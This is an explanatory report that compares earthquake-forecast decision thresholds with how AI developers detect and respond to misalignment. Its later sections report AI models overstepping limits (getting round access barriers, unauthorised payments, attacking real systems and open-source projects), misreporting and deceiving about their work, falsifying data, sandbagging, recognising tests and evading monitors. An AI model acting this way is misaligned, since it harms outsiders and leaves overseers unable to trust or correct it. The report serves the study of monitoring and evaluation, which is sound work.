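A rough calculation shows why a general evacuation fails this test. The earthquake killed 309 people in and around a city of about 70,000, equal to roughly 0.4% of the city's population. If the probability of such an earthquake was 0.01% per day, the average resident's daily chance of dying was about 1 in 2 million, and a day's evacuation was worth about 40 cents per resident. Even at the highest probability in the table, 0.45%, it was worth about $20. This leaves out smaller earthquakes, which can also kill, but they would have to add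 a lot of risk to justify emptying the city.

People in fragile houses face a much higher risk. If the daily probability of an earthquake is 0.45%, a $50 evacuation is worth its cost when the earthquake would kill about 1.1% of the occupants. At a probability of 0.01%, it would have to kill half of them to justify the same cost. Gulia and colleagues found that the risk to people in the weakest type of building, with walls of dry stone, mud or adobe, passed the $50 threshold three days before the earthquake.

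That doesn't mean the authorities should have evacuated those houses in April 2009. Gulia and colleagues analyzed the sequence knowing how it ended, and they say the method needs testing on many others, including swarms that weren't followed by a large earthquake. If its 0.45% estimate were accurate, officials would order about 220 days of evacuation for each large earthquake, and many residents would stop complying well before then.

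The local habit of going outside after a strong shock looks sensible by comparison. It takes little effort, and the danger under the clustering formula is highest immediately after a shock. With p = 1 and c of about 15 minutes, a typical value, roughly half of the earthquakes that a shock triggers over the following week come in the first six hours. The L'Aquila earthquake struck less than three hours after the second of that night's two shocks.

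### Precautions that cost very little

Evacuation is only the most expensive of many possible responses. Douglas and Azarbakht report estimates that the risk analyst Gordon Woo made for Emilia, in northern Italy, in June 2012, a month after destructive earthquakes there. Dividing the cost by the avoidable loss gives the probability at which each action starts to pay:

| Action | Cost | Avoidable loss | Pays above |
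|---|---|---|---|
| Restock civil protection supplies | €1,000 | €500,000 | 0.2% |
| Bring in more soldiers and firefighters | €5,000 | €1,000,000 | 0.5% |
| Remove stocks from a petrochemical complex | €20,000 | €20,000,000 | 0.1% |

The round numbers are rough estimates, but they show how far the threshold can fall when an action is cheap. Even cheap actions are not always worth taking. In L'Aquila, ordinary clustering models put the weekly probability of a magnitude 6.3 earthquake at no more than 0.07%, which is below all three thresholds. A magnitude 5.3 earthquake was about ten times as likely, so the same actions could have been worth taking if a shock of that size would have caused comparable losses.

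Such borderline cases are hard to judge because the inputs are so uncertain. Woo (2017), in *Quantitative Protocols for Decision-Making in Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, thinks the probability could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, and so could the ratio of loss to cost. He therefore suggests giving decision-makers a colour code for each action, based on its expected benefit divided by its cost:

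| Benefit divided by cost | Confidence that the action pays | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 60% | Green |
| 2 to 5 | 70% | Blue |
| 5 to 10 | 80% | Orange |
| More than 10 | 90% | Red |

Woo calls the table illustrative, and it is more cautious than his assumptions require. If, as he supposes, a tenfold error in each input is a three-standard-deviation event, a ratio of 5 should give about 93% confidence. But extra caution makes sense when nobody has measured the errors. The colours leave officials room for judgement, and Woo would also let residents make their own choices. For example, someone in a weak building might stay with relatives in a stronger one, which costs far less than an organised evacuation.

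Douglas and Azarbakht mapped where in Europe acting on a raised earthquake probability would be worth the cost. Their 96 maps cover crises of 7 and 30 days, up to 1,000-fold increases in probability, and actions costing from a tenth to a ten-thousandth of the loss they prevent. In Italy, Greece, Turkey and Iceland, an action costing less than 0.1% of the loss can be worthwhile after even a moderate rise in probability. In the Alps, the Pyrenees and southern Spain, the rise must be very large. Such a rise would probably happen less than once in 50 years, so few people would have experience of what to do.

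These results probably make forecasting look somewhat better than it is. Douglas and Azarbakht kept the raised probability constant throughout each crisis, although it normally falls, and they left out the running costs of a forecasting system and indirect costs such as lost business. The gains they used also came from very active areas such as Italy and California, and nobody knows whether gains are similar in quieter regions.

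### The 2011 guidelines

The commission published its main recommendations in October 2009 and its full report in 2011. It had examined six countries (China, Greece, Italy, Japan, Russia and the United States) and found that several forecast aftershocks but none had a regularly updated national system. Its guidelines for Italy cover four things:

- **Publication.** The authorities should publish probabilities continuously, including when they are low. People would then learn how much the numbers normally vary, and rumours like those about radon would have less of a vacuum to fill.
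- **Testing.** Forecasters should check each model against past earthquakes and then, for as long as it is in use, against new ones. It has to do better than the long-term average.
- **Thresholds.** Officials should decide in advance which actions to take at which probabilities, and justify the choices with an analysis such as a comparison of costs and benefits.
- **Roles.** An independent panel of experts should evaluate the models and interpret their results for the head of the Civil Protection Department. Scientists estimate the hazard, while officials and individuals decide what to do about it.

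The panel would meet in quiet periods as well as crises, and would assess outsiders' predictions. This would have avoided much of the confusion of March 2009. But someone still has to put a value on lives and disruption to set a fixed threshold. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that no formal method existed for turning earthquake probabilities into actions, and that the extra benefit of short-term forecasts had not been "convincingly demonstrated".

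### Scoring forecasts of rare events

Counting correct answers is useless when the event is rare. At L'Aquila, someone who said "no large earthquake tomorrow" every day would have been wrong about once in 450,000 days. Seismologists instead look at the probability a model gave to what actually happened. A common score for each day is

ln p if the earthquake happens, and ln(1 − p) if it does not

where p is the model's probability. Scores closer to zero are better. For the day of the L'Aquila earthquake, a forecast of 0.45% scores −5.4 and the long-term average of 0.0002% scores −13.0, so the higher forecast wins by 7.6 points. It loses about 0.0045 points on each quiet day. A model that gave 0.45% every day would therefore lose its whole advantage after about 1,700 quiet days, or less than five years. The score rewards a model for raising the probability before an earthquake and penalises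 it for keeping the probability high the rest of the time.

A model may score well on one earthquake by luck, so forecasters also check its reliability, meaning whether earthquakes happen as often as it forecasts. On days when a model gives a 0.45% chance of a large earthquake, one should follow about once in 220 such days, so observing even ten would take about 2,200 such days. No single region will have that many within a lifetime. Researchers therefore pool data from several regions and test forecasts of smaller earthquakes, which are much more common.

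The day after the L'Aquila earthquake, Italy's national geophysics institute began producing experimental daily aftershock forecasts, and later tests found that these tracked the sequence reliably. Gulia and colleagues say that clustering models always beat time-independent ones by a large margin in formal tests. But most of the evidence comes from small earthquakes and aftershocks. A model can forecast those well and still be badly wrong about the chance that a swarm will end in a disaster, which is the probability officials most need.

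Researchers can also adjust a model until it fits past earthquakes, so the commission puts particular weight on tests against future earthquakes. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international project, runs such tests under common rules.

### Objections to short-term forecasting

Antonella Peresan, Vladimir Kossobokov and Giuliano Panza objected in 2012 that the commission had favoured short-term clustering models of little practical use. They preferred methods that use patterns in earthquake activity to raise an alarm over a wide area for months at a time. Some of these methods had already undergone years of real-time testing. Peresan and Kossobokov had worked on such methods, so they had both expertise and a stake in the argument.

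The commission had considered pattern-based methods and accepted that some might do better than long-term averages, but it thought their error rates and large alarm areas made them unsuitable for official predictions. The criticism is fair, though low probabilities also limit the use of clustering models. An alarm lasting months at least leaves time for slower work, such as inspecting schools and hospitals. Settling the matter requires comparing the methods in the same prospective tests.

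Kelin Wang and Garry Rogers raised a more basic objection in 2014, arguing that people should always be prepared and that preparedness should not rise and fall from day to day or week to week. Earthquakes often come without foreshocks, and a low forecast could make people careless. Strengthening a building protects it whether or not anyone forecasts the earthquake, and the work takes far longer than any forecast allows.

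Jordan and three other seismologists replied the same year that forecasting can improve preparedness, though they did not regard it as a substitute for safe buildings. The commission had already said that strict building codes and strengthening buildings were the most effective measures available. Residents also ask what a swarm means whether or not officials have a forecast, and someone like Giuliani will answer if officials don't.

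Wang and Rogers are right that people should permanently take precautions that are justified by the long-term probability of an earthquake. Taking down a loose shop sign for a week makes little sense if the owner could secure it for the same price. A short-term forecast helps only with actions that are too expensive or disruptive to keep up all the time, such as keeping extra firefighters on duty or sleeping elsewhere for a few nights. Few actions fit that description, but some of them save lives.

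### Forecasts in Italy

Italy's geophysics institute later built a prototype called OEF-Italy, which uses data from its monitoring network to update short-term earthquake probabilities. Other researchers added software that converts these probabilities into expected numbers of collapsed buildings, homeless residents, injuries and deaths. The institute tested whether the system would help the Civil Protection Department. This was a more modest aim than the commission's recommendation to inform the public continuously.

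Central Italy had another series of earthquakes in 2016. Douglas and Azarbakht cite research showing that the weekly probability of damaging shaking near the town of Norcia had risen about a thousandfold before the largest earthquake, on 30 October. That earthquake killed almost nobody because most residents had already left the many buildings damaged by earlier shocks. Leaving saved lives, but the visible damage had given people a stronger reason to leave than a forecast could.

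### Japan's advisories

Japan has gone further in telling the public about small probabilities. Its main concern is the Nankai Trough, a fault zone off the Pacific coast. South China Morning Post's *Tsunami from Japan megaquake could destroy 2 million cars* (2026) reports a government estimate of a 60% to 90% or higher chance of a huge earthquake there within 30 years. If the risk is constant over that period, this is roughly 0.06% to 0.15% a week. The details below about the 2024 and 2025 advisories are widely reported but still need checking against the original announcements.

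On 8 August 2024, a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck near the western end of the Nankai Trough. The Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first megaquake advisory for the trough, which lasted a week. Officials put the chance of an earthquake of about magnitude 8 or more in that week at roughly 0.5%, compared with about 0.1% normally. They based the estimate on a worldwide count of 1,437 earthquakes of at least magnitude 7, six of which were followed by a much larger one nearby within a week. With only six cases, the true figure could plausibly be between 0.15% and 0.9%.

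The government asked people to check their supplies and escape routes and otherwise carry on as normal. But shoppers emptied shelves of water and rice, some resorts closed their beaches during the peak holiday season, railways slowed their trains, and the prime minister cancelled a trip abroad. No huge earthquake followed. The economist Takahide Kiuchi had estimated that cancelled travel would cost about 196 billion yen, or $1.3 billion.

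At a probability of 1 in 200, spending 196 billion yen is worthwhile only if it would prevent about 39 trillion yen of losses if the earthquake happened. If a life is valued at $1 million, as Gulia and colleagues did, the response would have had to save about 260,000 people, close to the government's worst-case estimate of all deaths. At $10 million per life, it would have had to save 26,000. The real cost was probably less than 196 billion yen, because many people spent the money later or elsewhere. Following the advice cost little, and most of the cost came from people and businesses doing more than it asked, as with the British pill warning of 1995.

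An advisory issued at a 0.5% probability should be followed by no such earthquake 199 times out of 200, so the quiet week neither made this one a false alarm nor confirmed the estimate. The public reaction is easier to learn from, and it suggests that officials should tell hotels, railways and local governments in advance which precautions a 0.5% probability does and does not call for.

In December 2025, after a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Aomori, the agency used its separate advisory for the northern Pacific coast for the first time. It estimated about a 1% chance of a magnitude 8 or larger earthquake within a week, and again none followed.

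Japanese officials do not always give a probability when they warn of further earthquakes. On 28 July 2026, a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck Kumamoto, in the southwest. According to People's Daily's *Chinese embassy in Japan urges citizens to remain vigilant against earthquake risks* (2026), the agency warned that earthquakes of similar magnitude could strike within the next week. In 2016, a magnitude 6.5 earthquake in Kumamoto was followed 28 hours later by one of magnitude 7.3, which killed people who had gone back indoors. After the first earthquake, the agency had spoken of aftershocks, which many residents took to mean that the worst was over. It later stopped using the word in its warnings. Telling people that a similar earthquake may follow corrects that misunderstanding, but without a probability they can't judge whether a week away from home is worthwhile.

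## What developers can observe about misalignment, and when they act on it

Seismologists can test a forecast against decades of recorded earthquakes. AI developers have no comparable record of misaligned models, so they judge a model by indicators whose error rates are mostly unknown. By late 2026 they were using four:

| Indicator | What developers count | Published error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in simulated work | Share of test runs in which the model misbehaves | None for predicting behaviour in real use |
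| Monitoring of real use | Flags per task or per reply | Some from staged misbehaviour, none from live use |
| Incident reports | Harmful or unauthorised acts that someone noticed | None |
| Audits of model internals | Internal activity linked to behaviour such as deception | A few from experiments, none for the newest models |

### Tests in simulated work

In a propensity evaluation, testers repeatedly put a model in an invented situation where it could misbehave and count how often it does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra, released that September, with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, the model should stop when it meets a barrier such as an access-denied message. Sol looked for a way round the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In simulated offices with email, browsers and sales software, Sol caused an outcome such as an unauthorised payment in 18.8%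 of runs and Astra in 3.4%.

These rates depend heavily on the test. OpenAI designed the office tasks to be tricky, so the results probably overstate how often either model would do such things at work. Giving Sol written instructions about when to ask for approval cut its rate from 18.8% to 8.0%. In another test, Sol tried to get round an automatic safety reviewer in 5% of runs. That rose to 7.3% after OpenAI slightly revised the test, so a trigger set at 6% could have gone off without any change in the model.

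A model that never attacks off-limits targets in one test may still do so in a similar one. OpenAI gave Sol and Astra very hard hacking exercises and planted a second, easier target that was outside the assignment. Sol attacked the planted target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. But the UK's AI Security Institute ran its own simulated hacking exercises, in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by using false identities to slip malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

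OpenAI also tries to forecast behaviour in real use. It took 54,218 past tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had each model redo the last step. Another AI system simulated the responses of the software tools. A monitor graded the results from 0 to 4, where level 3 means something a user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times at level 3 or above and Sol 73 times.

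Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap, but OpenAI does not report how many of the flags were correct. If the monitor wrongly flagged only one harmless task in 2,000, it would produce about 27 false flags, most of Astra's total. The comparison between the models could still hold, but the estimate of how often Astra seriously misbehaves would be much too high. Level 4 is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. Outside tests designed to trigger a level 4 flag, every one so far has been false.

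### Why a clean result can mean little

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Developers look for this recognition, called evaluation awareness, in the reasoning that models write before they act. Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 0.76% for the several models that had done the original work.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra showed awareness of being tested at much higher rates, reaching 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo did not regard the low rates of falsification as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra often showed this awareness and Apollo had only three days for testing.

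Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and that an aligned model passes a set of tests 95% of the time. A misaligned model also passes 95% of the time if it recognises the tests, but only 10% of the time if it doesn't.

| How often a misaligned model recognises the tests | Chance of misalignment after a pass | Chance of misalignment after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.2% | 67% |
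| Half the time | 5.8% | 51% |
| Nine times in ten | 9.2% | 23% |
| Always | 10% | 10% |

If the model recognises the tests nine times in ten, a pass barely lowers the probability that it is misaligned, but a failure still more than doubles that probability.

OpenAI repeated its comparison using only tasks where neither model's reasoning showed awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This check covers only awareness that the models put into words. The simulated tasks were also fairly realistic. When a judge model had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

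A model's awareness that it is being tested can also make it look more dangerous than it is, since it may do something harmful only because it thinks nothing around it is real. The UK institute could not tell how much this explained Astra's attacks.

### Monitoring real use

Monitoring avoids some of these problems because it observes models doing real work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system with several stages. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems that examine the model's reasoning and actions. The system adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it monitors.

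OpenAI has measured how well monitors catch misbehaviour that it staged. In one test, a monitor that saw both reasoning and actions caught every attack on a planted target. But testers could instruct Astra to misbehave in ways that some monitors missed. For live use, OpenAI doesn't report what share of flags are false or what share of misbehaviour goes unnoticed. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it warns users that the system will sometimes stop legitimate work. Yan and colleagues found many false alarms in other agent monitors, which suggests that this problem can be large.

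Anthropic's published figures have the same gap. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the company's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that automated monitoring found the model getting round restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 replies and being clearly dishonest in fewer than 1 in 500,000. These rates count only detected behaviour, so the dishonesty rate would also be low if the monitor missed most cases. The same model behaved destructively 18% to 25% of the time in a test where the testers had written the start of its response.

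### Incidents

Incident reports count only the events that someone noticed, so, like reports of drug side effects, they can't reliably show how often such events happen. Two groups of incidents in 2026 changed what developers did. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while attempting a hacking test. In the other, Anthropic's models attacked real systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations.

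The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a configuration error connected Anthropic's tests to the open internet, although the models had been told they had no access. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. One outside partner built all the tests involved, so the four cases are not independent evidence of how often such errors occur.

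To test whether the models would have behaved differently had they known the targets were real, Anthropic edited a transcript to make this clearer. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm. Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned but narrow, because the models kept to the exercise and did not hide evidence. It also thought the behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use. That is a reasonable reading of these cases, but we cannot tell from them how often models do milder things that nobody notices.

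### Audits of model internals

Researchers can also look inside a model for activity that accompanies misbehaviour. Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated* describes one such pattern, which Anthropic's researchers associated with desperation, in an unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The pattern grew stronger under pressure and made blackmail and cheating more likely. The finding does not show how often an auditor relying on the pattern would be wrong.

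Some experiments have measured error rates. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a simple detector on the internal activity of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. When set to flag 1% of ordinary replies, the detector caught 95% to 99% of deceptive ones. But if one reply in 10,000 were deceptive, such a detector would raise about 100 false alarms for each real case. Its accuracy could be quite different on newer models or on deception that arises without prompting.

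### What the safety frameworks tie to evidence

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework bases its main requirements on a model's capabilities. If a model reaches the High level of a dangerous capability, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before releasing it. At the Critical level, the requirement also covers development. The company's leaders decide whether the safeguards are sufficient. They can accept or reject the recommendation of an internal group, and a board committee oversees them.

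OpenAI applied these rules to Astra before it was certain that the model had reached the Critical level for hacking. On 7 August 2026, it said it could not rule that out. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, as the framework required. By 1 September, further tests had convinced the company that Astra was at that level.

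The framework covers misalignment mainly through such thresholds. Once a model is this good at hacking, OpenAI has to guard against the model's own unauthorised actions as well as malicious users. A less capable model would not trigger the same requirements, even if it behaved worse.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also tied their misalignment provisions to a model's capabilities. Once a model could fully automate a junior researcher's work, Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy called for a written case that misalignment risks were acceptable. Anthropic tried out this kind of case in a pilot report, arguing that its summer 2025 models posed no significant risk of sabotage leading to catastrophe. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework included thresholds for a model's ability to reason about undermining human control, with automated monitoring as a possible response. Neither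 policy set a rate of observed misbehaviour that would stop a release. Both companies have kept revising these documents, so the 2025 provisions need checking against the current versions.

Some newer rules, mostly outside these frameworks, do respond directly to signs of misalignment:

| Action | What sets it off | Room for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses a training run, test or other activity | A top-priority alert that staff cannot conclusively show to be false within 30 minutes | Little |
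| Anthropic's software blocks an action and ends the task | A detector flags an attempt to escape a test environment, or unexpected internet access | None until a human reviews it |
| OpenAI withholds a model from internal use | Unsatisfactory results in alignment tests | Unknown, because OpenAI has published no pass mark |

OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a full trigger because it specifies in advance both the evidence that activates it and the response. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes the second rule in the table, under which the software acts before the model's command runs.

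Both rules interrupt a particular piece of work, which usually does little harm and is easy to undo, so many false alarms are acceptable. The criteria for larger decisions are less specific. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August while it strengthened security and gathered evidence of alignment. It has also said it will not accept a further loss of its ability to monitor models "beyond a limit" without new ways of demonstrating alignment, but it has not specified the limit.

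### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. It was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had become worse in two respects and was not reliable enough to release.

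*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or had not done. It also exceeded its authority by continuing without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI scrapped the release and decided to focus on making later models safer.

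No published rule required OpenAI to shelve the model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company's explanation, which implies that it had a standard. But OpenAI has not published the scores or said what score would have been good enough, so outsiders cannot tell whether it set the standard before or after seeing the results. On the public evidence, the decision was a case-by-case judgement, unlike the slowdown in August.

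The judgement looks sound, partly because OpenAI gave up relatively little by acting. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month. Customers therefore already had a strong model. Two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, had come out the week before the cancellation. Nobody will find out whether GPT-6.1 would have caused serious harm, so the decision can't be scored as a hit or a false alarm.

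### Anthropic tightens its tests

Anthropic also changed its practices after its models attacked real systems. It appears to have decided its response case by case, but one part, the detector that stops escape attempts, is a fixed rule for the future. According to The Next Web, the company searched 481 million transcripts, found four models that had reached the open internet and notified everyone affected.

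Anthropic used automated monitors to check transcripts of recent internal tests of unreleased models, including tests of hacking. Among the tests run inside its own sandbox, software that isolates a test from other systems, it found no model that had broken out to reach something off limits. Models had exploited various configuration errors but had not compromised any system outside the sandbox. This kind of search finds only what the monitors can detect, so it is better evidence about blatant escapes than subtle ones.

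Keeping tests off the live internet protects outsiders, but it may also help a model recognise a test, which would make clean results less informative.

### Should misalignment evidence carry a trigger?

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argued in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023) that ordinary tests of behaviour are trustworthy only if the model is not trying to fool the testers. Testers can partly get around this problem when measuring capability by training the model to do its best at a dangerous task. If it still fails, it probably lacks the ability. But training a model before testing what it would choose to do may change the choice.

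Apollo Research's *We Need a Science of Evals* (2024) objects more generally that small changes to the wording or format of a test can change the result, and that the field lacks the agreed methods that high-stakes decisions require. Instability like Sol's move from 5% to 7.3% after a slight revision would make a fixed threshold hard to defend. A developer could halt a useful model because of a quirk in the test, or release a dangerous one because it scored just under the threshold.

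In *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* (2024), Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubted that even such dramatic evidence would make developers act. Staff could dispute what the evidence meant, the model would be valuable, and competitors would be close behind. On this view, waiting for better measurements also risks error, because the company will interpret each ambiguous warning when it has the most to lose by stopping.

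A developer without a trigger still has a threshold for acting, but outsiders cannot see it and it can move under pressure. Nobody has measured how often developers misjudge when to act in this way. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on its own judgement, which counts against the most pessimistic version of Shlegeris's argument. But OpenAI had an affordable alternative, so the decision does not show what a company would do if stopping meant losing its main product to a competitor.

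The immaturity of the tests is a better argument against using them to clear a model than against using them to stop one. A trigger only has to respond to failures, and in the invented example a failure was still useful evidence at levels of test awareness that made a pass almost useless. That advantage could disappear if developers trained their models to avoid the trigger. A company that must stop at 5% has a reason to keep training until the result is 4%, and the model may learn to recognise the test without becoming any safer. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to target its planted-target test, though it did penalise cheating in other tasks. Outsiders cannot check this from the scores alone.

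## Which measurement practices carry over to AI

A score on an alignment test is hard to interpret when nobody knows how often the test is wrong. Drug regulators and reactor engineers have several ways to measure or limit errors in their indicators, and AI researchers have begun to try five of them. Each depends on an assumption that is only partly true for AI.

| Practice | What it assumes | Does AI meet the assumption? |
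|---|---|---|
| Reference sets | The known cases resemble the unknown ones | Doubtful, because researchers create the known cases on purpose |
| Negative controls | The danger is absent from the control | Often for a task, but not for a whole model |
| Sequential testing | All the data concern the same thing | Yes within one version of a model, but not across versions |
| Safety margins | The dangerous level is known | Not for misalignment |
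| Agreement between indicators | Their errors are independent | Often not |

### Models trained to misbehave

Drug regulators can check their methods against well-established side effects. AI researchers have hardly any confirmed natural cases of a model hiding its aims, so they train models to misbehave in a chosen way. They call these "model organisms", after the laboratory animals that biologists study in place of people.

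Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of an open model for *AuditBench*. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and further training made it less likely to admit the behaviour. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. Every model had a hidden behaviour and wrong guesses were not penalised, so these figures measure misses but not false alarms.

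*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) also included harmless models. Sandbagging means concealing an ability by doing badly on a test of it. One team prepared two models that sandbagged and three that did not, and gave some of them distracting habits such as overusing double negatives. A second team spent up to 160 hours of staff time trying to tell them apart. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three harmless models. With up to 80 more hours and permission to retrain the models, it got two right, fewer than the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin. Five models are too few to estimate error rates. But reading transcripts and varying the prompts had mostly worked in an earlier trial with simpler models, so success on easy cases was a poor guide to harder ones.

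It is also unclear whether planted misbehaviour resembles misbehaviour that arises naturally. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes. Models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but tools that read a model's internal activity found the quirk much more easily in some models than in others. The quirk was often harder to find in models that had learned it during a realistic stage of ordinary training.

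In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that training in a quirk can damage a model's other abilities, and that one common reading tool worked better on models that had stayed close to the original. Planted cases can therefore make detection look harder, not only easier, than it would be with a natural case.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned only a reflex, like an opossum playing dead, without aiming to mislead her. A detector could catch that reflex and miss calculated deception. They argue that developers need evidence that a detector works on calculated deception before they take costly action based on its results, such as pausing a deployment.

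Reference models are still useful because developers have little reason to trust a detector that fails on them, even if natural cases might be easier to detect. But developers should not treat a 58% success rate on planted behaviour as the test's sensitivity to real misalignment.

### Negative controls

Negative controls are cases where any flag must be false. They need the least adaptation because AI researchers can rerun a test with one thing changed.

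In one scenario in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), a model working at a bank's fraud desk could freeze an innocent customer's account. It did so in 7 of 8 runs when its instructions included a harmful goal and in none of 8 when they were neutral. This is good evidence that the instructions made the difference, but weak evidence about the false-alarm rate, because a true rate as high as 31% could still produce no cases in so few runs. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used a larger control. Its automatic grader flagged none of 400 answers from a model before any harmful training, which puts the false-alarm rate below about 0.75%.

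Controls also expose the grader's mistakes. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026), a grader flagged four of roughly 9,000 control answers as misaligned. One was a safe refusal that included crisis hotline details, and the same answer from a suspected model would have counted as evidence of misalignment.

However, an ordinary model is not always a clean control. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that one unmodified model, Gemma 4 31B, behaved deceptively about 70% of the time on its deception tests. Researchers who assumed a starting rate of zero would blame later training for behaviour that was already there. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that researchers studying AI scheming (the covert pursuit of misaligned goals) should not compare models with perfect behaviour, because models also make innocent mistakes. For example,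 one study of cheating at chess counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, although some may just have been bad moves.

Harmless tasks are easier to find than harmless models. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026) gave four models chances to sabotage AI safety research and compared the results with those from ordinary work, such as improving a model's mathematics. An automatic grader flagged some of the safety research as sabotage, but every flag that staff checked by hand was false. The AI running the tests had been told to look for misalignment, and it sometimes rewrote a harmless task to make it more provocative. The team had to remove those instructions to get a fair comparison.

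Developers can also use controls to set a detector's threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity for signs of falsification. At a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the runs in which a model had falsified something. At 1%, it caught 18.9%. The false-flag rate is per turn but the catch rate is per run, which makes the detector look better than it may be. If a run has 20 turns and the errors are independent, a 2% rate per turn would put at least one false flag in about a third of harmless runs.

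A threshold set on one kind of control may not suit another. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that detectors of this type can flag honest answers, and that different kinds of deception call for different detectors. A developer would therefore need controls that resemble the work it will monitor.

### Testing many versions

A developer may test a model repeatedly during training and then test every new version. Each test adds to the chance of a false alarm, as in weekly vaccine tests. If 20 versions are tested once each, and each test has a 0.25% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is no more than 5%. This limit holds however much the versions differ, because the chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the chances for each test.

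Vaccine monitoring can combine cases from different months, but results from an old version of an AI model may not apply to the new one. Each version therefore needs enough tests of its own to meet the stricter standard.

In an invented example, a developer accepts misbehaviour in 2% of runs and wants to detect a rise to 4%. If the developer does 500 runs and allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, the test flags a problem at 16 cases and detects the rise about 85% of the time. If the developer allows only a 0.25% chance, the threshold rises to 21 cases and detection falls to 44%. Doubling the runs to 1,000 under this stricter limit brings detection back above 80%. The developer can get the extra runs by paying for more computing, whereas a vaccine regulator has to wait for more patients.

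Sequential methods fit better within a single version, because the model stays the same while the evidence grows. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) applied e-values, the running scores that analysts can check as often as they like, to audits in which each result influences what the auditor tries next. Some of these audits were conclusive after only 20 observations. *E-valuator* (2025) applies similar statistics to programs that check an AI agent's work while the agent is working.

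An auditor who looks for many kinds of misbehaviour also has to limit the number of false discoveries. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, found that when existing AI-driven methods searched for patterns in a model's behaviour, 40% to 95% of the patterns they reported were false. An established statistical rule can limit that share to a chosen level α. If the auditor may test up to K patterns, the rule accepts the k patterns with the highest e-values, using the largest k for which

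k × (the kth highest e-value) / K ≥ 1/α

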